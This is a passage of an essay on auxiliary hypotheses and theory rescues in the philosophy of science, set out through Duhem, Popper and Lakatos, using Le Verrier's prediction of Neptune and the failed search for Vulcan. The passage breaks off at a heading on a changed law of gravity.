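# Auxiliary hypotheses that rescued scientific theories, and those that failed

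## Why can a failed prediction always be blamed on something other than the theory?

An auxiliary hypothesis is an assumption that scientists must add to a theory to derive a prediction from it. Newton's law of gravity gives the pull between any two masses, but the law alone is not enough to predict where a planet will be tonight. That calculation also needs the number of planets, their masses and distances, and enough optics to connect a planet with a spot of light in a telescope. When the observation disagrees with the prediction, scientists can give up the law or keep it and change one of the other assumptions. In the 1840s, astronomers kept the law despite the irregular path of Uranus, supposed that there was one more planet, and found Neptune. They also tried to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit with another planet, Vulcan, but it does not exist. Philosophers have argued for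 more than a century about what makes such a change sound.

The core theory is the set of central claims that a group of scientists is trying to keep. An anomaly is an observation that conflicts with what the core theory and its auxiliary hypotheses together imply. A rescue is a change to an auxiliary hypothesis that removes the anomaly without changing the core theory. Calling a change a rescue is not a criticism, since some rescues were correct.

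### Duhem's argument

According to Brenner (1990), in *Holism a century ago*, the French physicist Pierre Duhem first announced the general point in 1894, some twelve years before the book in which he worked it out at length. The argument of Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, is short enough to put in three lines:

1. If the core theory T and the auxiliary hypotheses A₁, A₂, … Aₙ are all true, then we will observe O.
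2. We do not observe O.
3. So at least one of T, A₁, A₂, … Aₙ is false.

Nothing in the third line singles out T.

Suppose a household fits a shower head that, according to its maker, halves the water a shower uses. The family's showers used to take 100 litres a day, so they expect to save 50 litres a day, or 1,500 litres over a thirty-day month. At the end of the month, the meter shows the same consumption as the month before. This disproves the maker's claim only if the other assumptions behind the expectation are true: everyone showered as often and as long as before, nobody watered the garden, the meter works, the meter reader copied the number correctly, and no pipe leaks. Someone who trusts the maker can suppose that a pipe began to leak that month, which is consistent with the reading.

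Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor. A watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel separately, but a doctor cannot dissect the patient and has to guess where the illness lies from symptoms that affect the whole body. Physicists similarly cannot check one assumption in isolation, because the instruments they might use depend on further assumptions. The household can test its meter more directly, with a bucket, but that test still assumes the marks on the bucket are accurate.

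Joy (1979) argues in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses* that Duhem's argument does not imply that any hypothesis can be saved by adjustments elsewhere, although several critics have read Duhem that way. It is always logically possible that the fault lies elsewhere, but there may be no believable alternative to blame.

The argument also doesn't make every assumption equally suspect. Duhem himself observed that a physicist who blames one hypothesis is vouching for all the others, so the verdict is only as good as the physicist's confidence in them. Bamford (1989) goes further in *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation*, arguing that a failed prediction need not count against the core theory even at first sight if scientists had adopted an auxiliary hypothesis for convenience and had little reason to believe it. For example, the failure counts against the shower head if a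 plumber checked the pipes for leaks last week, but it need not if nobody has looked at them for thirty years.

Someone who rescues a theory also can't prove their explanation for the failed prediction just by ruling out the other explanations they have thought of. If the family rules out the garden, the meter and longer showers, that proves there is a leak only if their list of possible causes was complete. Duhem held that a physicist can never be sure of having thought of everything, so he denied that any experiment could establish a theory by eliminating its rival.

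### Rules for changing an auxiliary hypothesis

If logic does not settle where the fault lies, telling good rescues from bad ones requires another rule. The philosopher Karl Popper wanted such a rule because he held that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it, and no theory would meet that condition if rescues were unlimited. He thought the followers of Marx, Freud and Adler had protected their theories with such unlimited rescues. Maher's *Popper on Auxiliary Hypotheses* quotes Popper's rule that a new auxiliary hypothesis is acceptable only if it makes the whole system more testable. In Maher's paraphrase, scientists may blame an auxiliary hypothesis only if they replace it with one that leads to new testable predictions.

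The leak meets this condition. To cancel the saving, it has to lose 50 litres a day, or about 2 litres an hour, so if the family shuts every tap for eight hours overnight, the meter should advance by about 17 litres. This is an independent test, meaning a check on the rescue that does not use the anomaly it was made to explain. The suggestion that the saved water went on household uses too small and scattered to trace removes the anomaly just as well, but it gives the family nothing to check.

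"More testable" is hard to define, however. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum showed in 1976 that Popper's definitions do not work, and Worrall (2003), in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, accepts the criticism. A rescue contradicts one of the old system's claims, so the new system cannot imply everything the old one did and more. The family's original assumptions, for example, already implied something testable, that the meter would stand still during the night. Worrall instead counts correct observational predictions that the old system lacked, excluding any data used to make the change.

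Popper's condition can also be met by adding an unrelated testable claim. Votsis (2016), in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters Within*, takes the hypothesis that Zeus throws thunderbolts when he is angry and adds the rate at which bodies fall near the ground. The combination has a true, testable consequence, but it explains lightning no better than the Zeus hypothesis alone. So extra testability may be necessary but is not sufficient, and it has to come from the rescuing hypothesis itself.

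The philosopher Imre Lakatos kept Popper's idea but thought scientists should apply it to a whole series of theories that share a core and differ in their auxiliary hypotheses. He called such a series a research programme. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, calls the shared part the "hard core" and the auxiliary hypotheses a "protective belt" around it. Scientists working in the programme agree not to blame the core when a prediction fails, and they change the belt instead. They are guided by what Lakatos called a positive heuristic, a partly worked-out set of hints about which complications to add next. Newton, for example, began with a single point-like planet going round a fixed sun. He knew this was false, and he knew roughly what he would have to add later.

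In a longer paper of 1970, Lakatos gave the definitions that philosophers still use. A series of theories is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some novel, unexpected fact. It is empirically progressive if observation also confirms some of these predictions. A programme is progressive if it meets both conditions and degenerating otherwise. Changes to a degenerating programme typically only explain facts that were already known, but a programme is also degenerating if its bold predictions keep failing.

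Lakatos's standard is much more lenient than Popper's. He used to tell his students an invented story in which a planet strays from its calculated path. A Newtonian supposes that a small unseen planet is pulling it, and looks for that planet with a bigger telescope. When he finds nothing, he supposes that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it, and sends a satellite to find the cloud. If the satellite finds no cloud, he can still blame its instruments. Every step adds something to check, and Lakatos asked only that the checks succeed now and then. He also denied that scientists should count a theory as falsified before they have a better one. His standard is hard to apply because he didn't say how often the checks must succeed, and he allowed that a degenerating programme can recover. It is also unclear whether anyone can apply his labels without hindsight.

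### Three complaints in one phrase

Critics of a rescue usually call it ad hoc, which is Latin for "for this". The literal meaning alone is not a criticism, because, as Worrall points out, nearly every rescue responds to a particular difficulty, including the famous successes. Lakatos distinguished three further things that critics may mean.

One complaint about an auxiliary hypothesis is that it can't be tested independently. Worrall's example is Immanuel Velikovsky, who held that a comet passed close to the earth in biblical times and caused catastrophes such as the fall of the walls of Jericho. Some peoples who kept good records at the time recorded nothing of the sort. Velikovsky proposed that they had found the events so traumatic that they collectively forgot them. He identified the peoples who had forgotten by their missing records, so his proposal was bound to fit those gaps, and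 there is no other evidence to check it against.

A critic may instead accept that the rescuing hypothesis was testable and object that it failed its tests. The family shuts the taps overnight and finds in the morning that the meter has not moved. It was legitimate to propose a leak, but the test shows that there wasn't one.

The remaining complaint is that the change doesn't fit with the programme. Suppose the family explains October by a leak, November by a guest who takes baths and December by a misread meter. Each explanation might be testable and even true, but nobody arrived at it from the claim about shower heads. Lakatos thought that good scientists dislike such changes even when they succeed. Of the three complaints, this one is the weakest sign that a hypothesis is false. Lakatos's own example was the formula that Max Planck gave in 1900 for the radiation of hot bodies, and quantum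 theory grew out of it.

The term "ad hoc", when used without qualification, is best kept for a rescue made only to remove one anomaly and lacking any independent test or support. Scientists use the term more loosely. Votsis quotes a survey by the historian Gerald Holton, which found that scientists called the ad hoc hypotheses they rejected "contrived", "unlikely" and "ugly", and the ones they accepted "natural" and "elegant".

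Scott (2011) argues in *Moving Too Fast* that a rule of method would be useless if it judged the same hypothesis differently depending on why a scientist proposed it, and this seems right. She imagines two scientists with the same evidence and background who propose the same hypothesis, one because it promises further predictions and the other because a powerful funder likes the old theory. She calls a hypothesis ad hoc when contrary evidence leads scientists to accept it even though the core theory, the other auxiliary hypotheses and the evidence do not together entail it. By this definition, the family would be moving too fast if they settled on a leak while longer showers were still possible. This is a reasonable warning about accepting a rescue, but it would be far too strict as a condition on proposing one.

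*The Hypothesis That Saves the Day* (Boudry, 2013) looks at how people use an excuse over time. Some parapsychologists have explained failed experiments by supposing that sceptical observers give off an influence that cancels psychic powers. Boudry objects that they can use this excuse after any failure and forget about it whenever the results are good.

### Prediction, fit and Bayes' rule

The monthly meter reading agrees with the leak, and so will the overnight one if it comes out as predicted. Most people would feel the overnight reading counts for more, and Worrall gives a reason. The family calculated the size of the leak from the missing 1,500 litres. If 900 litres had been missing, they would have calculated a smaller leak that fitted equally well. Because they would have got a fit whatever the meter showed, the fit cannot support the claim about the shower head. It does support the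 leak for someone who already accepts that claim. The overnight figure of 17 litres is different, because by then the family had no number left to adjust.

The overnight reading is a novel prediction, meaning one that follows from a rescue, was not used to devise it, and is not what rival theories would lead us to expect. This definition combines two ideas that philosophers often treat separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains novelty mainly by comparison with rivals, so a programme gets no credit for predicting what everybody already expected. Worrall asks whether the data were used to construct the hypothesis. Neither idea requires the fact to be unknown at the time.

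On the opposing view, these facts about the scientist are irrelevant, and only the logical relation between theory and evidence matters. Votsis gives some support for this view with a case in which two scientists independently arrive at the same hypothesis. The hypothesis explains two facts, but one scientist was trying to explain both and the other only one. If novelty depends on what the scientist was trying to explain, the hypothesis is ad hoc for one of them and not for the other, and it is hard to see how that could bear on whether it is true.

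The argument is strong against any account that depends on aims, but weaker against Worrall's. A neighbour might read the meter overnight first, get 17 litres, work out a leak of about 50 litres a day, and from that correctly predict the monthly total. The neighbour and the family used different readings, but both end up with one adjustable number and two readings that agree on it. One reading fixes the number, leaving the other to support the hypothesis. Anyone can see this from the hypothesis and the data, without asking who thought of what first.

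Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives a way of stating how much such support is worth. In odds form it is:

odds after the data = odds before the data × Bayes factor

or, for two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and data E,

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

where P(E | H₁) means the probability of E if H₁ is true. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data on one hypothesis divided by their probability on another.

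Let H₁ be that the shower head works and a new leak loses 50 litres a day, and H₂ that the shower head saves nothing and the pipes are sound. Both make the unchanged monthly reading about equally probable, so the Bayes factor for that reading is close to 1. H₁ has lower prior odds, because a leak of exactly that size starting in that month would be quite a coincidence. Suppose the prior odds of H₁ to H₂ are 1 to 10. The meter then advances 17 litres overnight. If the probability of this is 0.8 on H₁ and 0.02 on H₂, the Bayes factor is 40, and the odds become 4 to 1 in favour of H₁, the rescue. This calculation compares only H₁ and H₂. A useless shower head in a house with an old leak of the same size would make the 17 litres just as probable as H₁ does, so the Bayes factor between that hypothesis and H₁ is 1.

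## How did an unseen planet save Newton's theory in 1846?

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Astronomers then found in old records that earlier observers had seen the planet seventeen times, beginning in 1690, and had taken it for a star. Uranus takes 84 years to orbit the Sun, and with these sightings the record soon covered more than a full orbit. But no single orbit fitted all the observations. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) recounts that an orbit fitted to the sightings after 1781 missed the older ones, and an orbit fitted to the older ones missed those after 1781. The French astronomer Alexis Bouvard published new tables in 1821 that allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn, but Uranus soon strayed from those as well.

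The error also changed oddly. It grew towards 1800, levelled off, shrank during the 1820s, nearly vanished around 1830, and by the 1840s was larger than ever. *John Couch Adams* (Krajnović, 2020) puts it at up to 60 arcseconds, at a time when astronomers trusted their measurements to better than 5. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, so 60 of them are about a thirtieth of the width of the full Moon, too small a difference to notice with the naked eye.

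### The rival explanations

The simplest explanation was that the early observers had made mistakes. Bouvard leaned towards it, but he did not rule out another cause. MacTutor's *Mathematical discovery of planets* quotes an 1821 remark in which he left open whether some "foreign and unperceived cause" was acting on Uranus. Within a few years modern observations of the planet also departed from the tables, and errors in the old observations could not explain these new discrepancies.

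Others suggested that a comet had struck Uranus around 1781, which would explain why observations from before and after that date gave different orbits. But after a single collision the planet would have stayed on its new orbit, and the errors in its predicted position kept changing.

Two other proposals were that a thin medium was slowing Uranus down and that the planet had a massive unseen moon. Neither fitted the observations, which spanned more than a century. Drag always acts against the motion, so it cannot easily produce an error that grows, shrinks and grows again. A heavy moon would make Uranus wobble once each time the moon completed an orbit, far too fast to explain errors that took decades to build up.

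The remaining explanations were a change in the law of gravity or another planet. Nobody had tested Newton's law so far from the Sun, and George Biddell Airy, the Astronomer Royal, was open to the idea that it failed there. The German astronomer Friedrich Bessel tried a theory in which Saturn's effective mass is different when it attracts Uranus than when it attracts the Sun. He concluded that it did not work, but many other changes to the law were still possible.

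The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier did not refute the remaining explanations either. Laskar (2017), in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, quotes his paper of June 1846, in which he called a change in the law a last resort, to be considered only after every other cause had failed. He argued that astronomers had attributed unexplained irregularities to a flaw in the law of gravity before, and closer study had always shown that the law was not at fault. That record was a reasonable basis for giving a changed law low odds at the start, but it was not evidence from Uranus, and the same policy later misled Le Verrier about Mercury. In 1846 the policy left him with one hypothesis to try, a body that acts on Uranus continuously and changes the planet's motion very slowly.

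### Working back from the errors to a planet

Astronomers had often calculated how one known planet disturbs another. Le Verrier had to work backward from the disturbance to the planet causing it, which mathematicians call an inverse problem.

He knew Newton's law, the orbits and approximate masses of Jupiter and Saturn, and the observed positions of Uranus. He did not know the new planet's mass, its distance, the shape of its orbit or its position along that orbit. He also did not know the orbit Uranus would follow without the new planet. Nobody had ever seen Uranus free of the new planet's pull, so that pull affected any orbit fitted to the observations. Krajnović counts seven unknowns even in a simplified modern version of the problem. Three belong to the new planet (its period, its mass and the date when it lined up with Uranus), and four describe the undisturbed orbit of Uranus.

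Le Verrier's procedure went roughly as follows:

1. He recalculated the effects of Jupiter and Saturn on Uranus, since a mistake there could pass for an unknown planet.
2. He reworked the old observations himself and added 262 modern ones. The errors in the tables became smaller but remained well above the errors of observation.
3. He argued that the planet had to lie beyond Uranus. He then placed it in the plane of the Earth's orbit and set its average distance from the Sun at twice that of Uranus.
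4. He looked for the mass, position and shape of orbit that, together with a corrected orbit for Uranus, left the smallest errors. On 1 June 1846 he announced that at the start of 1847 the planet would be at about 325° of longitude, measured round the Sun, give or take 10°.
5. He refined the solution and on 31 August published a full orbit, with an average distance of 36.15 astronomical units (AU; one AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). The errors that remained in Uranus's position were down to a few arcseconds, for old and new observations alike.

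His surviving manuscripts for this work run to about 1,300 pages, apparently all in his own hand.

The distance in the third step came from the Titius-Bode rule, a numerical pattern with no theory behind it. The rule gives a planet's distance in AU as

a = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. (For Mercury, one drops the second term.) For Uranus, n is 6 and the rule gives 19.6, close to the true 19.2. Astronomers had also found minor planets at the distance for n = 3, where there had been a gap. The next value, for n = 7, is 38.8 AU, or about twice the distance of Uranus.

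Le Verrier needed an assumption like this because he could hardly separate the planet's distance from its mass using the errors alone. A planet's pull grows with its mass and weakens with the square of its distance, so a heavy planet far away disturbs Uranus much as a lighter one nearby does. Once he had assumed a distance, he could solve for the mass. The rule was a further auxiliary hypothesis, and it was false, because Neptune itself does not fit it.

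### Airy's question

Le Verrier had worked from the direction in which Uranus appeared. Airy had also measured its distance from the Sun, which is much harder. From observations made between 1833 and 1836, he concluded that Uranus was about 0.005 AU farther out than the tables predicted, according to DIO's *The Radius Vector*, a history of the dispute over this measurement. On 26 June 1846 he wrote to ask Le Verrier whether the new planet would account for this error too. MacTutor interprets the question as an attempt to determine whether the cause was a new planet or a failure of the inverse-square law, and Airy later called it an *experimentum crucis*, a test that decides between rival explanations.

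Airy's question was a good one because a hypothesis built on directions passes an independent test if it also gives the right distances. Le Verrier answered within two days that his theory corrected the distances, and Airy was impressed enough to get a search started at Cambridge.

But the test was probably weaker than Airy believed. DIO quotes the astronomer H. H. Turner, who wrote in 1904 that merely readjusting Uranus's orbit removed the error in distance, and that Le Verrier had said essentially the same in his reply. If Turner was right, a supporter of a changed law of gravity might have made a similar readjustment. Duhem's doubts about crucial experiments seem to apply to this test.

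### The night of 23 September

Few observers wanted to spend telescope time testing a calculation. On 18 September Le Verrier wrote to Johann Galle, an assistant at the Berlin Observatory, and asked him to look for the planet. The letter arrived on 23 September, and Galle got permission to observe that night. A student, Heinrich d'Arrest, joined him. They first looked for an object with a visible disc, as Le Verrier had advised, and found none. D'Arrest then suggested trying the observatory's new star charts, one of which happened to cover the right region. Galle read out the positions of stars while d'Arrest checked them against the chart. Soon after midnight they came to a fairly bright one that was not on the chart, and by the next night it had moved.

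The planet was 52 arcminutes from its predicted position by the figures Laskar takes from Le Verrier's reports, and 59 by those in Krajnović. Both distances are just under one degree, or about twice the width of the full Moon.

The Titius-Bode rule had already led some people to expect a planet beyond Uranus, so the idea that one existed was not entirely new. But François Arago, the director of the Paris Observatory, pointed out that October that the rule does not give a planet's direction. Le Verrier worked out the direction without using any sighting of the planet. A point chosen at random along the zodiac would have come within one degree of Neptune about once in 180 tries. His prediction was fully novel, because neither a changed law of gravity nor any of the other explanations gave astronomers a reason to look in that direction.

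The Cambridge search, by contrast, shows that a true hypothesis can easily fail a test. James Challis, who ran it, recorded Neptune on 4 and 12 August without realising it. He stopped comparing his lists for different nights after 39 stars, and the planet was number 49. Had nobody else looked, astronomers might have taken his failure to find the planet as evidence against it.

### Adams

Challis also had predictions from John Couch Adams, a young Cambridge mathematician who had begun work on Uranus in 1843. The astronomer John Herschel, William's son, made Adams's prediction public on 3 October 1846, after the discovery, and for a long time most histories gave Adams and Le Verrier equal credit. Adams's claim to that credit rests mainly on a note he is supposed to have left at Greenwich in October 1845, which gave a position less than two degrees from the true one. Historians have since raised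 doubts about the claim. Krajnović reports that the date on the note is vague and in different handwriting, and that Adams's later predictions were worse and ranged over some 20 degrees. Adams published none of his calculations until November 1846. The Greenwich file on Neptune was missing for more than thirty years, until it was found in Chile in 1999 among the possessions of an astronomer who had borrowed it.

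Adams did serious work on the problem, but he had no influence on the discovery in Berlin. His result roughly agreed with Le Verrier's, which helped persuade Airy that a search was worthwhile. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since both men started from the distance given by the Titius-Bode law and were fitting the motion of Uranus.

### Was the discovery a happy accident?

After following Neptune for a while, astronomers could see that it was not on the predicted orbit. Sears Cook Walker of the US Naval Observatory settled the matter by finding that the French astronomer Lalande had recorded Neptune as a star in May 1795, which gave Walker half a century of motion to work with. The table gives the orbits listed by Krajnović and the masses from *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (Batygin, Adams and colleagues, 2019). Eccentricity measures how far an orbit departs from a circle,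 which has an eccentricity of zero.

| | Le Verrier's prediction | Adams's prediction | Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the Sun (AU) | 36.15 | 37.25 | 30.11 |
| Distance at discovery (AU) | 33 | 32 | about 30 |
| Eccentricity | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.009 |
| Period (years) | 217 | 227 | 165 |
| Mass (Earth = 1) | 36 | 50 | 17 |

These errors were larger than Le Verrier had thought possible. In August 1846 he had stated that the average distance had to be between 35.04 and 37.90 AU, but the true value is far outside that range.

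In March 1847 the Harvard mathematician Benjamin Peirce told the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that Neptune was not the planet the calculations had predicted, and that Galle's discovery "must be regarded as a happy accident". *The curious aftermath of Neptune's discovery* (Kent, 2011) describes the alarm this caused. Edward Everett, the president of Harvard, asked Peirce to suppress the announcement because it was so improbable. Peirce replied that an error in his calculations was even more improbable.

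Besides the mismatch, Peirce had a technical argument. Two planets are near a resonance when the ratio of their periods is close to a ratio of small whole numbers. They then keep passing each other at nearly the same places, and their small pulls on each other can add up. Le Verrier's planet, with a period of 217 years, would have been near a 2:5 resonance with Uranus, while Neptune is near a 1:2 resonance. Peirce objected that Le Verrier had ignored the peculiar effects expected near 2:5, and that his results could not carry over to a planet on a different orbit.

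Le Verrier replied in 1848 that his critics were asking too much. Neptune had disturbed Uranus noticeably only between 1812 and 1842, around the time the two planets lined up in 1822, so the observations showed where Neptune had been in those years but little about the rest of its path. The observations also fixed its direction better than its distance. Placing the planet "a little too far" away could be offset by making it "a little too big", but nothing could have made up for an error in direction. He pointed out that his orbit gave Neptune's direction to within seven and a half degrees over eighty years.

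The geometry supports him, because although his orbit was too wide on average, it was also too elongated, and its near end ran close to Neptune's real path in the years that mattered. Batygin and colleagues add that Le Verrier and Adams predicted the planet's mass divided by the square of its distance much more accurately than either quantity alone. This seems overstated. Using the averages in the table, Le Verrier's ratio was about one and a half times the true value. That is more accurate than his mass, which was twice the true value, but less accurate than his distance, which was a fifth too large.

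The near 1:2 resonance between Uranus and Neptune helps explain why such a poor orbit gave such a good direction. *Neptune's Orbit* (Sheehan and Young, 2021) summarises a 1990 analysis by Lai, Lam and Young. Because of the resonance, part of Neptune's pull keeps almost exactly in step with Uranus's motion round the Sun. The effect looks like a slightly different orbit for Uranus, and astronomers had unknowingly built most of it into the orbit they assumed. In Krajnović's version of the calculation, Neptune's pull alone would shift Uranus by about 550 arcseconds, and the misjudged orbit by about 500. In the early nineteenth century the two nearly cancelled, leaving the 50 to 100 arcseconds that puzzled astronomers. Any assumed planet whose effect was close to the resonance, on either side of it, would give Neptune's direction from this remainder, provided astronomers looked not too long after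 1822. Le Verrier's solution met both conditions.

Luck played a part, because the same analysis shows that a planet on the opposite side of the Sun would have fitted the errors almost as well. Sheehan and Young call it rather fortuitous that Le Verrier and Adams both arrived at the right position. If they had chosen the other, Galle would have searched an empty part of the sky. So Peirce was right about the orbit but wrong to call the discovery an accident, since the method had narrowed 360 degrees down to two small regions.

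Peirce's later work supported Newton's law more strongly than the discovery of Neptune in Berlin had. William Lassell discovered Neptune's moon Triton in October 1846, and astronomers used its motion to calculate the planet's mass without relying on Uranus. They determined Neptune's orbit from direct observation. Peirce could therefore calculate Neptune's effect on Uranus without adjusting Neptune's mass or orbit to fit. He found that it accounted for the differences between Uranus's predicted and observed positions, including the one for the 1690 sighting that had given Le Verrier the most trouble.

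### How strong was the evidence before anyone looked?

Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, presents a Bayes factor for the planet that he credits to the physicist Edwin Jaynes. It starts from a simple model of the errors:

yᵢ = A gᵢ + εᵢ

Here yᵢ is the error in Uranus's position at the i-th observation, gᵢ is the pattern that a planet in a given place would produce, A is the strength of its effect, and εᵢ is random measurement error with standard deviation σ. If there is no planet, A is zero. If there is one, its strength is unknown beforehand, so Jaynes gives A a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation τ. Averaging over all values of A gives the Bayes factor for a planet against random error alone:

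B = (1 + λ)^(−1/2) × exp[½ × λ/(1 + λ) × z²]

where λ = τ² Σgᵢ² / σ² and z² = (Σgᵢyᵢ)² / (σ² Σgᵢ²). The quantity z is the number of standard errors by which the best-fitting A differs from zero. The first factor is a penalty for vagueness: the wider the range of strengths the hypothesis allowed in advance, the less credit it gets for fitting.

For a single observation with g = 1, measurement error σ = 5 arcseconds and τ = 50 arcseconds, λ is 100. If Uranus is 10 arcseconds from its predicted place, z is 2 and B is about 0.7, which slightly favours random error. If it is 60 arcseconds away, z is 12 and B is about 10³⁰. That figure overstates the evidence, because a normal distribution makes gross blunders almost impossible and real observers commit them. The formula also treats the pattern gᵢ as given, although Le Verrier had to work out the planet's place from the same discrepancies. Even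 so, random error cannot plausibly explain a long run of discrepancies this large.

But by the 1840s hardly anyone was defending random error. Costa concludes that Newton's law with an extra planet was enormously more probable than any rival, but the formula does not show this because it compares the planet only with random error. A changed law of gravity that produced the same pattern of errors would have the same Bayes factor of 10³⁰ over random error, so the Bayes factor between it and the planet would be 1. Before September 1846, the case against such a law rested on Bessel's failed attempt and Newton's good record.

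The sighting favoured Le Verrier's planet over a changed law of gravity. If Le Verrier was right to within the 10 degrees he had allowed in June, and every place in that range was equally likely, the chance of finding the planet within one degree of his best estimate was about 1 in 10. If the law was wrong instead, a planet there would have been a coincidence, with a chance of 1 in 180 even if some unrelated planet was certain to exist. The Bayes factor is then 18 in favour of Le Verrier's planet, and higher for anyone who doubted that an unrelated planet existed. The planet's mass, inferred from Triton's orbit, was further evidence, since a changed law gives no reason why a planet of just that mass should produce, by Newton's unaltered formula, the errors that Uranus had shown.

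## Why did the same move fail for Mercury?

Mercury orbits the Sun in an ellipse, and the point nearest the Sun is called the perihelion. Under Newton's law, the ellipse would stay fixed in space if Mercury and the Sun were alone. But the ellipse slowly turns, so the perihelion moves forward a little on every orbit. Astronomers call this precession.

Most of the precession they measure has nothing to do with Mercury. The Earth's axis swings round once in about 26,000 years, which shifts the reference point for the measurement. Most of the rest comes from the other planets. Over many orbits, Venus or Jupiter acts on Mercury much like a ring of matter outside its path. The ring pulls Mercury slightly outward, so that it has to go a little past a full turn before it is at its closest to the Sun again. Berche and Medina (2024), in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*, give a modern budget, rounded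 here:

| Source | Arcseconds per century |
|---|---|
| Swing of the Earth's axis | 5,025.6 |
| Venus | 277.9 |
| Jupiter | 153.6 |
| Earth | 90.0 |
| Other planets | 10.0 |
| Total explained | 5,557.2 |
| Observed | 5,599.7 |
| Left over | 42.6, give or take 0.9 |

The remainder is tiny. At 43 arcseconds a century, the ellipse would need three million years for one extra turn.

Le Verrier announced the discrepancy in September 1859. His evidence came from recorded times of Mercury meeting the Sun's edge during transits, when the planet crosses the face of the Sun. Laskar recounts that the calculated times were wrong by several minutes, too much for Le Verrier to blame on observers as skilled as Lalande and Cassini. Adding 38 arcseconds of precession per century removed the errors almost completely. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb repeated the work in 1882 with more transits and raised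 the figure to 43 arcseconds.

The known planets could not easily account for the unexplained part of Mercury's motion. It could have been explained if Venus were about a seventh heavier, but Venus would then also have pulled harder on the Earth, which was inconsistent with the Earth's observed motion.

### A planet inside Mercury's orbit

Le Verrier tried the kind of explanation that had worked for Uranus. He needed a mass between Mercury and the Sun that was large enough to turn Mercury's ellipse but too small to disturb Venus or the Earth noticeably. According to *A special centennial* (Sheehan and Misch, 2016), he calculated that a planet at 0.17 AU would have to be about as massive as Mercury. He saw at once that such a planet would outshine Mercury, so people should have seen it during total eclipses or as it crossed the Sun. He thought a ring of small bodies was more likely, and asked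 astronomers to check whether any small spots on the Sun were really planets in transit.

In December a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to Le Verrier that he had already seen one. On 26 March 1859, from his private observatory at Orgères-en-Beauce, he had watched a small black dot move across the Sun. Le Verrier visited him unannounced, questioned him about his instruments and methods, and was convinced. Le Verrier calculated an orbit and named the planet Vulcan. Another astronomer, Emmanuel Liais, said that he had been observing the Sun from Brazil at the same time and had seen nothing unusual.

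Even if Lescarbault's one doubtful sighting was real, the planet he reported could not explain Mercury's motion. Le Verrier estimated from the size of the dot that its mass was about a seventeenth of Mercury's, and he placed it 0.143 AU from the Sun. Pogossian (2022), in *Vulcan and Anomalous Displacement of Mercury's Perihelion*, simulated the solar system over a thousand years with and without such a body. At about Le Verrier's distance, it added less than 1 arcsecond a century to Mercury's precession, and even at the most favourable distance, 0.18 AU, it added less than 2. To produce the full 43 arcseconds, Vulcan would need 1.6 times Mercury's mass at 0.18 AU, or more than three times Mercury's mass on Le Verrier's orbit, which is over fifty times his estimate.

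The anomaly also gave observers much less guidance than the errors of Uranus had. Those errors had revealed Neptune's direction because they changed over time, but Mercury's perihelion just drifts steadily. If the unseen planet is replaced by a ring spread along its orbit, the advance it causes is, to a first approximation,

advance per orbit ≈ (3π/2) × (m/M) × (R/p)²

where m is the planet's mass, M the Sun's mass, R the planet's distance from the Sun, and p a length fixed by Mercury's orbit (0.37 AU). The approximation comes out somewhat low, but it shows the problem. The formula contains a mass and a distance, which one can trade against each other, and no direction at all. Pogossian's simulations agree: it made almost no difference where on its orbit Vulcan started. Le Verrier therefore took Vulcan's orbit from Lescarbault's dot, whereas he had calculated Neptune's from the anomaly itself.

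Vulcan had a specific distance, tilt and period of about 20 days, which Le Verrier used to announce when it should next cross the Sun. It satisfied Popper's rule as well as Neptune had. But two warnings in 1860 had no counterpart in 1846. A planet heavy enough to explain Mercury's motion should already have been conspicuous, and the planet Lescarbault reported was not heavy enough.

### Searching beside the Sun

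Observers looked for Vulcan at the eclipses of 1860, 1868 and 1869 without success. The best claim of a sighting came from the eclipse of 29 July 1878, which crossed the western United States. James Craig Watson, a professor at Michigan who had discovered many asteroids, set up a small telescope at a railway stop in Wyoming. He had memorised the positions of all the stars down to seventh magnitude (a little too faint for the naked eye) in a strip 15 degrees long around the Sun. His telescope had no position scales, so he had fixed paper circles to its axes and recorded positions on them in pencil. During less than three minutes of darkness he marked two reddish objects, and he was sure that at least one was not a known star. He ran to ask Newcomb, who was observing nearby, to confirm the sighting, but Newcomb was busy measuring a star.

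Lewis Swift, a well-known comet hunter, then reported a strange object from near Denver, which at first seemed to be one of Watson's. After both men corrected their figures, the positions no longer matched, and their reports together would have required four new planets. Watson's rival Christian Peters pointed out that a slight bend in the pointer or a hurried pencil mark would have been enough to turn two ordinary stars in Cancer into two planets. Most astronomers accepted this explanation. Watson spent his last year and several thousand dollars on an underground telescope that was supposed to show Vulcan in daylight. His successor finished it, but nobody ever saw even a star through it.

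With photography, the search relied less on hurried observation and memory. Lick Observatory in California built a camera with four tubes to cover a wide strip of sky on both sides of the Sun. Clouds spoiled much of its work in Sumatra in 1901, and in 1905 three Lick parties encountered clouds in Labrador and Spain and dust in Egypt. In 1908, on Flint Island in the Pacific, the plates recorded 300 stars, some about sixteen times fainter than the naked eye can see, and all of them were already known. W. W. Campbell, the observatory's director, declared the observational problem closed.

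He was clearly right about a single planet, since a body about as bright as Mercury would have stood out on those plates. A swarm of small bodies was harder to exclude in 1908, but later searches have excluded that too. Pogossian cites a study of images from NASA's two STEREO spacecraft that found nothing wider than 5.7 kilometres in the zone where such bodies could have stable orbits. It would take about a billion bodies of that size, each as dense as Mercury, to make up 1.6 Mercury masses.

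### A slightly different law

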